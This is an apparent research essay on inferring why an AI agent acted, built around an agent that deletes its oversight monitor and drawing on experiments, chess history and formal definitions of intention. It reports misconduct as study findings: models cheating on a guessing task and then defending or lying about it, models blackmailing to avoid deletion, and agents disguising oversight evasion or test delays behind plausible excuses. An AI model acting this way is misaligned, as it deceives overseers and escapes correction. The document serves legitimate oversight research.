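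An observer who could rearrange the world at will would need only about 30 experiments to measure how much an agent values each of 1,000 situations, to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can test many situations at once. The observer would first offer the agent choices between pairs of situations, halving the number of candidates for the best one each time, and find the worst one in the same way. They would then compare each remaining situation with a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent had no preference. If the agent is indifferent between a situation and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best, that situation is worth 0.7.

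Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also tried simulated mazes of 100 squares in which they could move only the walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, their best estimates were off by more than 5 points on the square where they were least accurate. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many possible rewards as they could was effective.

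However, no number of mazes would expose a perfectly bad planner. It would choose the worse option in every comparison, so the method would yield the opposite of its true reward. The mazes also cannot rule out an agent that cares about nothing, because it could have behaved as observed in every one.

New environments are more useful for separating explanations that predict different behaviour. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two simple agents to fetch a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. In the test maze, the pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Both agents went left for a left-hand pill about 99.6% of the time. When the experimenters moved the pill independently of the floor, one agent still did so 99.6% of the time, but the other did so only 53.6% of the time. The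 second agent had learned to follow the floor, because the floor had matched the pill in all its training mazes. Counterfactual tests on language models use the same idea.

Even a very good record of an agent's behaviour in familiar environments would leave some uncertainty about how it would act in unfamiliar ones. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives a theoretical limit on how well an observer can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone. The paper assumes that the agent acts on a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings work.

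### Knowing the population

Sometimes the investigator can't experiment and has only one record of one agent. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with two identical rooms, each containing a red pill and a green pill. The gate to one room opens at random, and the agent goes in and takes the red pill. The investigator wants to know whether the agent would have taken the red pill if the other gate had opened.

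To answer this, they assumed that every agent loves either red or green and that the two types are equally common. They trained an agent of each type and ran simulations to see how often it took each colour. Their results imply that each agent took its favourite about 99.6% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the observed agent loves red is:

(0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

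The agent would take the red pill in the other room with probability 0.996 if it loves red and 0.004 if it loves green. The overall probability is therefore 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004, or about 0.992.

One action gives near certainty here only because the experimenters knew the population. If one agent in 1,000 loved red and the rest loved green, the same observation would raise the probability that the agent loves red to only about 20%. The probability also depends on which types of agent the investigator considers. Suppose a third of agents love red, a third love green, and a third always take the pill nearest the gate, which happened to be red. The probability that the agent loves red is now only about 50%. Déletang and colleagues conclude that without a suitable reference population, nobody can make meaningful claims about what such an agent would have done.

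To build part of a reference population, investigators of the deleted monitor could train some agents to evade oversight and others to misread file names, then measure how often each type issues the same command. They would still need to know how common each type is among agents like the one that acted. A newly released model may have no earlier cases to count, so two investigators who start from different guesses could reach opposite conclusions about the same deletion.

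## Does a plausible explanation show that the agent had good reasons?

Investigators who have only one record of one agent can still use the plausible-explanation test by looking for a reasonable rationale for the action. The test is quick and needs no access to the agent, and people often use it on each other. Finding a good reason shows that the action was defensible, but showing that the agent acted on that reason takes more work.

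### Running the test

To test the agent that deleted its monitor, an evaluator first works out the best reason the agent could have had for deleting it. If the user had asked for a faster program and the monitor added 40 milliseconds to every step, deleting it would have helped with the task.

The evaluator next checks whether the agent had the information and ability that the rationale requires. If the agent had timed the monitor or read a file that listed the delay, the rationale remains plausible. If it had never looked at any timings, it probably didn't delete the monitor for that reason. Similarly, an agent that had never managed to predict a crash ten minutes ahead probably didn't foresee one three hours ahead.

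The evaluator then works out what else the agent would have done if the rationale were its real reason, and looks for it. An agent that wanted speed would probably time the program again after the deletion, tell the user about the improvement and remove other slow components. Suppose the agent left alone a logging component that added 200 milliseconds. If an agent that wanted speed would do this 10% of the time, and an agent that wanted to escape monitoring would do it 80% of the time, this observation favors the second explanation by a factor of eight. In practice these percentages would be rough guesses.

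The most useful predictions are those on which the competing explanations disagree. All three agents in this table delete a slow monitor, so the deletion alone doesn't favour any of them:

| What the agent wants | Slow monitor | Fast monitor | Slow component that monitors nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faster program | Deletes | Keeps | Deletes |
| No monitor | Deletes | Deletes | Keeps |
| No monitor, but only acts when it has an excuse | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |

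Speeding up the monitor would expose an agent that simply wants it gone, but not one that waits for an excuse to delete it. To expose the second agent, the evaluator has to slow down a component that monitors nothing and see whether the agent leaves it alone. An even more careful agent would delete that component too. The planner and reward result implies that no set of situations can rule out every such explanation, though this agent would have to do a lot of legitimate work to hide its motive.

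Constructing a plausible rationale can help an evaluator judge the action, even without finding out why the agent took it. If the agent also had the necessary information and permission, and no better option was available, the deletion was sound whatever caused it. But the company needs to know the agent's actual reason to choose its safeguards.

If an evaluator can't find a rationale for an agent's action, that is weak evidence against the agent, because the evaluator may have missed the right one, as the commentator on AlphaGo's move 37 did at first. Evaluators who rely on this test can therefore overrate an agent when a good reason is easy to invent and underrate it when the real reason is hard to imagine.

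### Deep Blue's odd moves

People have accused Garry Kasparov of being too generous in this way in his 1997 match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Kasparov, then world champion, was winning the first game when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, put a rook on a square where it lost immediately. In the popular version of the story, the move came from a bug, Kasparov took it for a sign of deep calculation, and his shaken confidence cost him the match. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

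The evidence for the bug is good. In an online computer chess discussion, *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Hyatt first dismissed the idea as nonsense. He accepted it after another participant quoted *Behind Deep Blue*, a 2002 book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers. According to the quoted passages, Deep Blue was going to play a different rook move that would have prolonged the game. The same bug had made a related machine give away a pawn in a training game, and one of the team fixed it on the night after the game against Kasparov. Murray Campbell, another designer, similarly said in Foo's (2014) radio story *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* that the program was calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second.

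These accounts come from colleagues, so they are not independent, but Hsu's book appeared ten years before the story became popular. Outsiders can also partly check the accounts, since IBM released the complete computer logs in 2000, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*.

Retellings are less reliable about what the bug did. Finley (2012) reports in Wired that Deep Blue could not select a move and picked one at random. According to its designers, the program had found a reasonable move but failed to play it. If the designers are right, a perfect record of the program's calculations would have contained good reasons for a move it didn't make.

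The claim that Kasparov saw depth in the move is much weaker. It comes from *The Signal and the Noise*, a 2012 book by the statistician Nate Silver. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Silver's account as saying Kasparov concluded that the machine could calculate that it would be checkmated 20 or more moves later. Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. In his own book, Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable one computers make when they are losing, and his aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the story ridiculous. Kasparov may have preferred not to admit that a bug had fooled him, but the people who contradict him were guessing at his thoughts. Sources also disagree about who said that he took the move for a sign of "superior intelligence". Finley attributes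 the line to Campbell, while Boyd, of the University of Houston, attributes it to Silver.

The claim that the bug cost Kasparov the match is weaker still. Campbell called it his theory and said he didn't know whether it was true, and Hyatt called it speculation.

The explanation that Deep Blue foresaw a checkmate about 40 moves away, counting both players' moves, could have been tested. In a log that Hyatt reproduces from the second game, the program ran out of time at a recorded depth of 12. Chess programs search some forcing lines much more deeply than others, so the log isn't conclusive, but it makes such foresight look unlikely. A program choosing moves to delay defeat also wouldn't have picked one that lost immediately.

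There is better evidence that Kasparov overestimated Deep Blue in the second game, when he resigned in a position he might have been able to draw. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov didn't try for the draw because he assumed the computer would never have allowed one. Collins, summarizing Kasparov's book, likewise writes that Kasparov wasn't looking for chances he thought a computer would have spotted. Campbell also thinks Kasparov overestimated the machine, but he attributes this to the bug, while Greengard attributes it to a very strong move Deep Blue played earlier in the second game.

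That strong play also led Kasparov into the opposite mistake. Chess computers of the time were known for taking pawns whenever they could, and he had set a trap that relied on this. Deep Blue instead played two quieter moves that left him no way to fight back, and Kasparov accused IBM of letting a human intervene. Many retellings, including Finley's, confuse this episode with the bug.

The moves have an ordinary explanation. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Albert Silver, 2015) reports that three leading chess programs of 2015 all chose the first one. For the second, Hyatt cites Deep Blue's log. The program initially ranked a queen move first, but when it searched one step deeper, its score for that move fell from 55 to 32, and it switched to a bishop move that it scored at 37. The log came from the company accused of cheating, but Hyatt's own program, running on newer hardware, also dropped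 the queen move and chose the bishop move within half a minute.

Even Deep Blue's designers struggled to give reasons for its individual moves. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after it lost an earlier match to Kasparov, Campbell said that its choices were hard to explain because each involved a search of about 20 billion moves. Hsu added that the team could see only one line of play from each search.

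### Limiting the acceptable reasons

An evaluator with enough freedom over what goals and beliefs to assume can find a reason for any action. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) makes this point formally about human choices, by studying people who adjust their goals or beliefs to justify decisions that turned out to be mistakes.

In their main example, Bob pays $100 for a ticket to a basketball game 60 miles away, and there is a snowstorm on the day of the game. Suppose the game is worth $180 to him and driving through the storm is as bad as losing $200. He ends up $100 down if he stays home and $120 down if he goes, so he should stay home. But if he goes, he can tell himself that he loves basketball so much that the game is worth $300, and then buying the ticket no longer looks like a mistake.

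Eyster and colleagues assume that Bob chooses whatever gives the highest value of:

(1 − γ)u + γ(v − v*)

In this formula, u is what he really gains or loses, and v is what he gains or loses according to the rationale he adopts. v* is the best he could do by that rationale if he were choosing again from the start. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about justifying himself. Staying at home scores −100 at best. If he goes and values the game at $300, v equals v*, so the second term is zero and going scores −120(1 − γ), which is better than −100 if γ is greater than 1/6.

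Suppose Bob can adopt what Eyster and colleagues call a stoic rationale, under which all courses of action are equally good. Then v always equals v*, so he can justify whatever he does. He no longer needs to drive through the snow to feel better about the ticket, and the theory makes the same predictions as one in which nobody rationalises. They therefore argue that the set of available rationales must be limited.

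An evaluator of AI agents who accepts "it made no difference to the agent" as a good reason can excuse deleting the monitor, keeping it or deleting the whole program. A reward of zero everywhere likewise fits any behavior. The evaluator should therefore decide which reasons are acceptable before looking for one that fits, just as poker analysts should settle their value estimates before seeing the hands.

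Eyster and colleagues suggest including only rationales that match choices people in the relevant population make when they know all the facts. Some fans would pay $100 for a ticket and drive through a snowstorm, but virtually nobody would pay $100 to eat the ticket. For a coding agent, the relevant population might be competent engineers, who sometimes remove a monitor because it is slow. Few would remove the only monitor from a program that runs once a night to save a thousandth of a second.

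This rule could be unfair to an agent that is more capable than the people it is compared with. Perhaps no human expert would have chosen AlphaGo's move 37 during the game. The condition that people know all the facts helps, because the evaluator can ask what experts would choose after seeing where the move led.

An evaluator also has to limit the beliefs that a rationale may assume. In one version of the theory, people keep their goals and change their beliefs, which can excuse just as much as changing their goals. Deleting a monitor is reasonable if the agent thinks the monitor is a leftover test file. But the evaluator shouldn't accept this excuse if the agent had read the file's first line, which identifies it as the live monitor.

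Even a well-chosen list won't catch an agent that knows what is on it. Eyster and colleagues describe an earlier model by Ridout in which a person with a motive they must hide chooses only actions that some justifiable preference would favour.

Suppose an agent schedules jobs on a company's computers and may postpone any of them for maintenance. It is trying to delay safety tests, which make up a tenth of the jobs. Each postponement has a good rationale, but if nine of the first ten affect safety tests, maintenance is a poor explanation for the pattern. If maintenance affected jobs at random, the chance that at least nine of the ten would be safety tests is about 1 in 110 million. The explanation could still be innocent, such as the safety tests all running on one faulty machine, but the evaluator could check that.

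Judging agents by whether they can justify themselves may also change what they do. Eyster and colleagues point out that their formula also describes a worker who is rewarded for past performance and has some influence over how the boss measures it. Such a worker has a reason to continue a failing project, because abandoning it would show that starting it was a mistake. An AI agent trained under similar conditions might learn to continue failing projects too. If it had moved half a company's data to a new system before discovering that the move was pointless, finishing might look easier to justify than stopping.

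### Reasons written for someone else's moves

Some researchers have deliberately built systems that give plausible reasons. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) did this for an agent that plays *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They wanted to explain the agent's moves as a human player would, and said that the explanations need not reflect how the agent made its decisions.

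Researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played a game, which produced 225 moves paired with explanations. They used these to write rules that generated many similar sentences, then trained a neural network to translate a move and its surroundings into a suitable sentence. On three test maps, the network's explanation matched the rule for that situation 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always choosing the most common kind of explanation. But these figures measure how often the network gave the kind of reason that the rules assigned to the situation, not whether it gave the agent's reason.

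Ehsan and colleagues then asked 53 people to imagine sheltering in a dome while robots fetched the food they needed to survive. Each person watched videos of three robots that behaved identically, sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing. One robot gave human-sounding reasons for its moves, one only announced its moves, and one displayed numbers. Participants most often ranked the robot that gave reasons first for satisfaction. One participant felt able to get into its mind, and another said it was like a friend. Since the robots behaved identically, these impressions must have come from how they communicated.

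*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a later account of the project, says this phase aimed to show that generating such rationales was technically possible. The next phase examined more closely how people responded to them. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 explained moves from 60 players and trained two versions of the network. One used only the area around the frog as input, while the other used the whole board and tended to produce longer explanations that mentioned future moves.

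The two versions could produce different explanations for the same move. When the frog moved right, the explanation from the version with the narrow view was that there were cars to the left and in front. The explanation from the version with the full view was that a more central position would leave more time to react to cars from either side. Either would be a good reason to move right, so a reader who saw only one might easily accept it.

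In the first of two studies, 128 people rated explanations of five moves. They preferred the network's explanations to ones chosen at random from the players' recordings, but liked the best human explanations even more. In the second, 65 people compared the two versions of the network. Of these, 48 had more confidence in the ability of the agent with the longer explanations, and 15 in that of the agent with the shorter ones. Participants said the agent with the longer explanations seemed to think things through and plan ahead.

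But human players had made all five moves, and the network had only written reasons for them afterwards. The participants credited an agent with foresight because of text that had no influence on its moves. The players may well have planned ahead, but the network had no access to their plans. Most participants also said they would prefer the longer style from a companion robot that had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18), which is when an evaluator most needs to know the real reason.

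These studies measured what people liked, and nobody asked the participants to tell real reasons from invented ones. Participants might have been more careful if they had been looking for deception. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues proposed a useful follow-up in which researchers would add more and more errors to the explanations and see when people lost confidence.

AI judges can also give too much credit. The judge in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* did so, and METR found that the AI analysts in one of its 2026 investigations were credulous.

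### Explanations that hide the exceptions

Someone could deceive an auditor with an invented explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues call one version of this fairwashing, in a 2019 paper of the same name. A company whose model makes unfair decisions fits a simpler, more acceptable model to those decisions and presents that model as the explanation.

Suppose a bank's system approves loans for 70% of men and 50% of women. The bank writes a short set of rules about income and debt that would approve 60% of each. The rules must disagree with the system on at least 10% of each group, but they could agree on everyone else. The bank could then truthfully say that its rules match 90% of the system's decisions, and an auditor who read only the rules would find no difference in approval rates between men and women.

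The auditor could discover the problem by looking at the other 10%. Every man in that group got a loan that the rules would have refused, and every woman was refused a loan that the rules would have approved. An honest but imperfect summary could also be wrong 10% of the time, but its errors would be unlikely to favour men so consistently. To see this pattern, the auditor needs the system's actual decisions and the sex of each applicant. If the bank chooses which decisions to share, it can leave out the ones that don't fit the rules.

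An explanation of an agent's behaviour can hide the important cases in the same way. Suppose an agent deletes 100 components in a month, 90 of them slow. "It deletes slow components" accounts for 90% of its deletions. If the other ten were all fast monitors, that explanation leaves out the only deletions the company needed to worry about.

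## Can the agent's own account, given afterwards, be trusted?

An investigator can ask an agent for its reasons instead of guessing. If the company asks its coding agent why it deleted the monitor, the agent will almost certainly give a clear and sensible answer, but a program can produce sensible reasons for moves it had nothing to do with, as the *Frogger* network did. The answer is good evidence only if the agent would have answered differently had it acted for a different reason.

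### How to put the question

The simplest way to get an agent's account is to continue the conversation by adding a question to the end of its record. The model then answers with that record still in its input. A language model has no separate memory of what it did, so it has to build its answer from the text of the record, the internal states it computes while processing that text, and what it has learned about the reasons people usually give. The last of these is enough to produce a convincing answer. If the software has shortened (compacted) the record, the model has even less information, which may be why Claude Mythos 5's answers changed so much from one compaction to the next.

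Investigators can also show a fresh copy of the model the record or a description of the situation, then ask in the third person whether the agent behaved properly, or ask what the copy would have done. The reply is evidence of what the model knows and how it judges such an action when someone else takes it. It is poor evidence of why the original agent acted, because the copy has only read about the case.

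A company can require the agent to write a justification with each action. The agent then gives its reason before anyone knows how the action turned out or accuses it of anything. But an agent that expects someone to read the justification may give the most respectable reason. In the funding-email experiment, for example, Kimi K2.5's justifications cited investor protection more often than ethics, although removing the ethical material changed its behaviour most.

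An innocent answer is usually weak evidence, whichever method the investigator uses. Suppose 95% of agents that wanted a faster program would say that the monitor was slow, and 80% of agents that wanted to escape monitoring would say the same. The answer then favours the innocent explanation by a factor of only about 1.2. An admission is usually more informative, because an innocent agent has little reason to make one. However, language models tend to agree with whoever is questioning them, so an accusing question may produce a false admission. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives this tendency as one reason to doubt models' explanations of themselves. It also notes that those explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so an investigator should ask the same question many times.

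### The secret-number experiment

Aditya and Gerson compared first-person and third-person answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that writes long reasoning traces. The model had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in at most 15 guesses. After each wrong guess, a program replied "higher" or "lower", but 30% of these replies were false. The program's source code showed which file held the number, so the model could cheat by opening it.

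An honest player would usually fail. A reply that is right 70% of the time carries at most about 0.12 bits of information, so fifteen replies carry less than 2 bits, and picking out one number from 1,024 takes 10. The only other way to succeed is by a lucky guess, which the program always confirms. Kimi K2 Thinking read the file in 76.8% of runs, compared with 6% for Kimi K2.5. When the experimenters made every reply true, so that the model could find the number by repeatedly halving the range, Kimi K2 Thinking still read the file in 8.1% of runs. Most of its cheating therefore seems to have been a response to the task's difficulty.

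After runs in which the model had cheated, Aditya and Gerson continued the conversation and asked whether its solution was legitimate. It said yes in 16 of 20 cases (80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%). When they gave the model a run or a description of the task in a new prompt and asked the same question in the third person, it never called the solution legitimate. They don't say how many third-person answers they collected, but even if there were only 20, the difference would be far too large to be explained by chance.

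The third-person answers show that the model could recognise the act as cheating, so ignorance of the standard doesn't explain its first-person answers. Aditya and Gerson suggest that it had to some degree rationalised what it did. Its traces offer some support for this, because they often contained the phrase "But maybe we can cheat", which uses the word "cheat" for the kind of plan the model later defended.

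In a separate test, the experimenters staged a security audit. They told the model that they had no logs of the run and would disqualify any model that had used an illegitimate solution, then asked it to explain its method. In 4 of 20 cases it lied and said it had used binary search. This suggests that, at least by then, the model saw the truth as something to hide. Aditya and Gerson caution that the lies show how the model judged its actions on reflection, but not that it intended to deceive anyone when it opened the file.

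Self-justification is only one possible explanation of the gap. A model that tells an auditor about a binary search it never ran could also call its solution legitimate without believing it. The model also had different information when it answered the two questions. The first-person question followed the whole run, including reasoning often hundreds of paragraphs long, while some third-person prompts may have contained only a description of the task. People also rarely ask whether someone else's solution was legitimate unless they suspect it wasn't, so the model may have read suspicion into the third-person question and agreed with it.

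The first-person answers may even have been accurate. In some traces the model treated the task as a hacking puzzle, where the point is to find the hidden answer, and in one it noted that the instructions forbade writing Python code but not reading files. If the model believed this at the time, "legitimate" was an honest answer, and the third-person answers reflected a stricter standard.

A further experiment could test whether Kimi K2 Thinking would also defend cheating it had not done. The experimenters could insert another model's cheating into the conversation as if Kimi K2 Thinking had done it, then ask whether it was legitimate. If the model defended this cheating as often as its own, its answers would depend on the role it had been given rather than on any information about its own reasons.

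Asking whether the solution was legitimate would also miss an important influence on the cheating. Traces that began by discussing the rules, the grading and what the test expected led to cheating more often than traces that went straight to the problem. When Aditya and Gerson restarted the model from two different opening paragraphs, it cheated in 96 of 147 runs with one and 63 of 167 with the other. The effect could be even larger for Kimi K2.5, which had cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When they restarted it from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. If a model attributed its cheating to the difficulty of the task, its account would be true but incomplete.

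### Confabulation

People also give false accounts of their own behaviour without meaning to deceive, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by inferring a plausible cause, as an observer would. If so, a person's own account may be no more accurate than an observer's guess.

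In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models, which often followed a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it in their explanations. The models wrote these explanations before answering, so asking for reasons in advance doesn't guarantee that they are the real ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the dataset. An investigator therefore can't assume that a model which explained itself accurately on one task will do so on another.

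### Can a model report its own internal states?

To check a model's report of its internal state, a researcher has to know what that state is. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, solved this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by creating the state. Lindsey asked a model to talk about a word and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern associated with that word, and added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

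To pass, the model had to say that it noticed a thought before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly. Without the first requirement, the injection might have made it write the word, and it could then have inferred from its own text that something was wrong. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 passed in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it more agreeable.

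Opus 4.1 still failed about four times out of five. In one failure, Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it succeeded, Lindsey could verify only that it had noticed the injection and named the right concept. The model often also described what the experience was like, and may have made those details up. It did much worse when Lindsey replaced the specific question with a general one about whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. An investigator who doesn't know what to ask about would have to rely on similarly general questions.

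Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles questioning an agent after it has acted. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked the model about it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations just before the word, the model could accept it as intentional. The model's reports of what it meant to do therefore seem to depend partly on its earlier internal states. The report was still false in this case, because the intention it claimed had come from Lindsey.

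These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the two most capable did best, so newer ones may be more reliable. But noticing an injected word is much simpler for a model than reporting why it deleted a file. Lindsey also cautions that the experiments put the models in an unnatural situation, and that it is unclear how the results apply to ordinary use.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models to report what they have done wrong. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, taught agents to call a reporting tool whenever they covertly misbehaved. In their tests, this cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. They also describe work in which researchers train a model to confess after a task and reward the confession separately from the main answer, which should remove some of the incentive to defend a bad answer. In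 another approach, models trained to admit factual errors also became more willing to admit hidden objectives.

A confession can alert investigators to an action they would have missed, but it may not explain that action. An agent that deleted its monitor to make a program faster might report the deletion just as readily as one that did so to escape oversight. An agent that deleted the monitor by mistake might report nothing because it hadn't recognized the mistake.

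### Testing an explanation by prediction

An investigator who doesn't know the true cause of an action can still test the agent's explanation by checking whether the agent behaves as the explanation predicts. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader who accepts this explanation will expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If the model says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions.

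Chen and colleagues measured an explanation's precision, meaning how often the model's answers to new questions match what the explanation leads people to expect. Precision was low and didn't correlate with how plausible the explanation was. An evaluator who accepts an agent's account because it sounds reasonable is therefore relying on a quality that didn't predict accuracy in these tests.

Later results are more favourable, though they vary by task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that models' explanations helped users predict how the models would summarise news, but were less satisfactory for medical suggestions.

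Researchers measure how much an explanation helps by comparing predictions made with and without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other language models as the predictors. Explanations from every model it tested improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. At that rate, a predictor that was right 70% of the time without the explanation would be right 80% of the time with it. Weak models tended to give less useful explanations, but above a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations weren't consistently better.

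These gains show that the explanations contain information about the models' behaviour. They don't by themselves show that the models have special access to their own reasons, since an outsider might have written equally useful explanations. To show special access, a model's account of its own behaviour would have to be more useful than one that another model wrote from the same record.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested explanations of odd behaviour that arose without a planted cue, mostly in response to prompts from real users. Their system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each prompt and has an AI investigator look for something unexpected. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B stated that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returned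 numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. The parameter names "max" and "min" had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

In another case, closer to the behaviour of an agent, a model invented a file name when it used a tool. The investigation traced this to an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. Someone who saw only the invented name might have suspected the model of trying to deceive the user.

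Karvonen and colleagues used these investigations to test whether an AI could predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved its rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15. The predictor could read the transcript, and in some tests it could also use one of three tools that interpret a model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, although such tools had helped in earlier studies where researchers had planted the behaviour. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other.

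They then trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. For example, Gemma might have to predict whether renaming the parameters would change its description of the function. The trained models did substantially better on new investigations and on questions with planted hints, which they hadn't seen in training. Success with hints alone would have been less convincing, because a method by Hase and Potts, cited by Karvonen and colleagues, gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions.

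Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker, mixed results. Investigators need these explanations most, because they could point to a cause the investigators hadn't thought of. If investigators already suspect that the monitor's speed mattered, they can test this by changing the speed and replaying the agent.

### Using the answer as a lead

Even an unreliable account can help investigators choose what to change in a counterfactual test. An unexpected answer may be especially useful. For example, the agent might mention a misleading comment in a file nobody had thought to read. Investigators can then test whether removing the comment changes what the agent does, without having to believe its account.

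They should run the test even if the agent gave the same reason in its trace before acting. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case where models threatened with deletion blackmailed people, apparently to save themselves. Sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed people.

Aditya and Gerson regard it as an open question when follow-up questions reveal an agent's real motives and when they produce confabulation. Until researchers know more, it is better to ask questions whose answers an experiment can check. Asking "Why did you delete the monitor?" makes it easy for the agent to make up a reason, so investigators could instead ask "Would you have deleted the monitor if it had added no delay?" and compare the answer with replays. Even a truthful no would not prove that the delay was the motive, because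 the agent might delete monitors only when it has an excuse.

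## How can intention be calculated when the environment can be modelled?

The program that steers a self-driving car can't give even an unreliable explanation of why it hit a pedestrian. But a street is much simpler than the files and messages a coding agent deals with. Engineers can list the combinations of positions and speeds that matter and estimate how likely each is to lead to another. An investigator with such a model can calculate how likely a collision was given how the car drove, and compare that with how likely it would have been if the car had driven differently. To interpret the comparison, the investigator needs a definition of intending an outcome.

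### What it means to intend an outcome

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of an agent's beliefs and values. The beliefs are probabilities over different accounts of what causes what, and the values are scores for the possible outcomes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. It says that an agent intends an outcome when some other action would be just as good as the one it chose if the outcome were certain to follow. For example, if Alice waters her plants but would no longer want to if they were certain to grow anyway, she intends their growth.

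This definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if the insurer were certain to pay anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Some legal definitions also count almost certain side effects as intended, which is known as indirect intent. Under the narrower definition, an agent can do serious and foreseeable harm without intending it, so showing that it didn't intend the harm doesn't clear it of blame.

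Suppose a faster program is worth 5 points to the agent that deleted its monitor, and the effort of deleting a file subtracts 1 point. Deleting the monitor is then worth 4 points and keeping it is worth 0. If the program were going to be fast anyway, keeping the monitor would be worth 5 points and the agent would have kept it, so the agent intended to speed up the program. If the company were going to stop reading the monitor's reports anyway, keeping it would still be worth 0 and the agent would still have deleted it, so the agent didn't intend to escape oversight.

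The agent still intended to remove the monitor. If someone else had been about to remove it, the agent could have had its faster program without removing the monitor itself. Ward and colleagues count every necessary step in a successful plan as intended, including a coffee-fetching robot's resistance to being switched off before it has fetched the coffee. An agent that wants speed and an agent that wants to escape oversight can therefore both intend to remove the monitor. To tell them apart, the investigator has to ask what the removal was for.

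An agent may also have two reasons for an action, either of which would be enough. Suppose speed and freedom from oversight are worth 2 points each and deleting the monitor still loses 1, so deleting it is worth 3 points. If the program were fast anyway, keeping the monitor would be worth only 2, and the agent would still delete it. The same is true if oversight were going to end anyway. Keeping the monitor becomes better, at 4 points, only when both outcomes are certain. In such cases, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good, and they count everything in that set as intended. So if an investigator speeds up the monitor and the agent deletes it anyway, speed may still have been one of the agent's reasons.

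Ward and colleagues also criticise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. As they read it, an agent intends a result if it acts to influence that feature of the world and the result is the best one possible under its policy. Suppose a video app's algorithm earns a reward when a user watches, and a higher one when the user falls asleep with the app running, but can't influence whether the user falls asleep. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues' definition excludes that case because it doesn't allow an agent to intend an outcome that the agent doesn't believe it can affect.

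### Testing the definition on behaviour

An investigator usually can't observe an agent's beliefs and values, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that relies only on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does when the investigator makes that outcome certain in the agent's actual surroundings.

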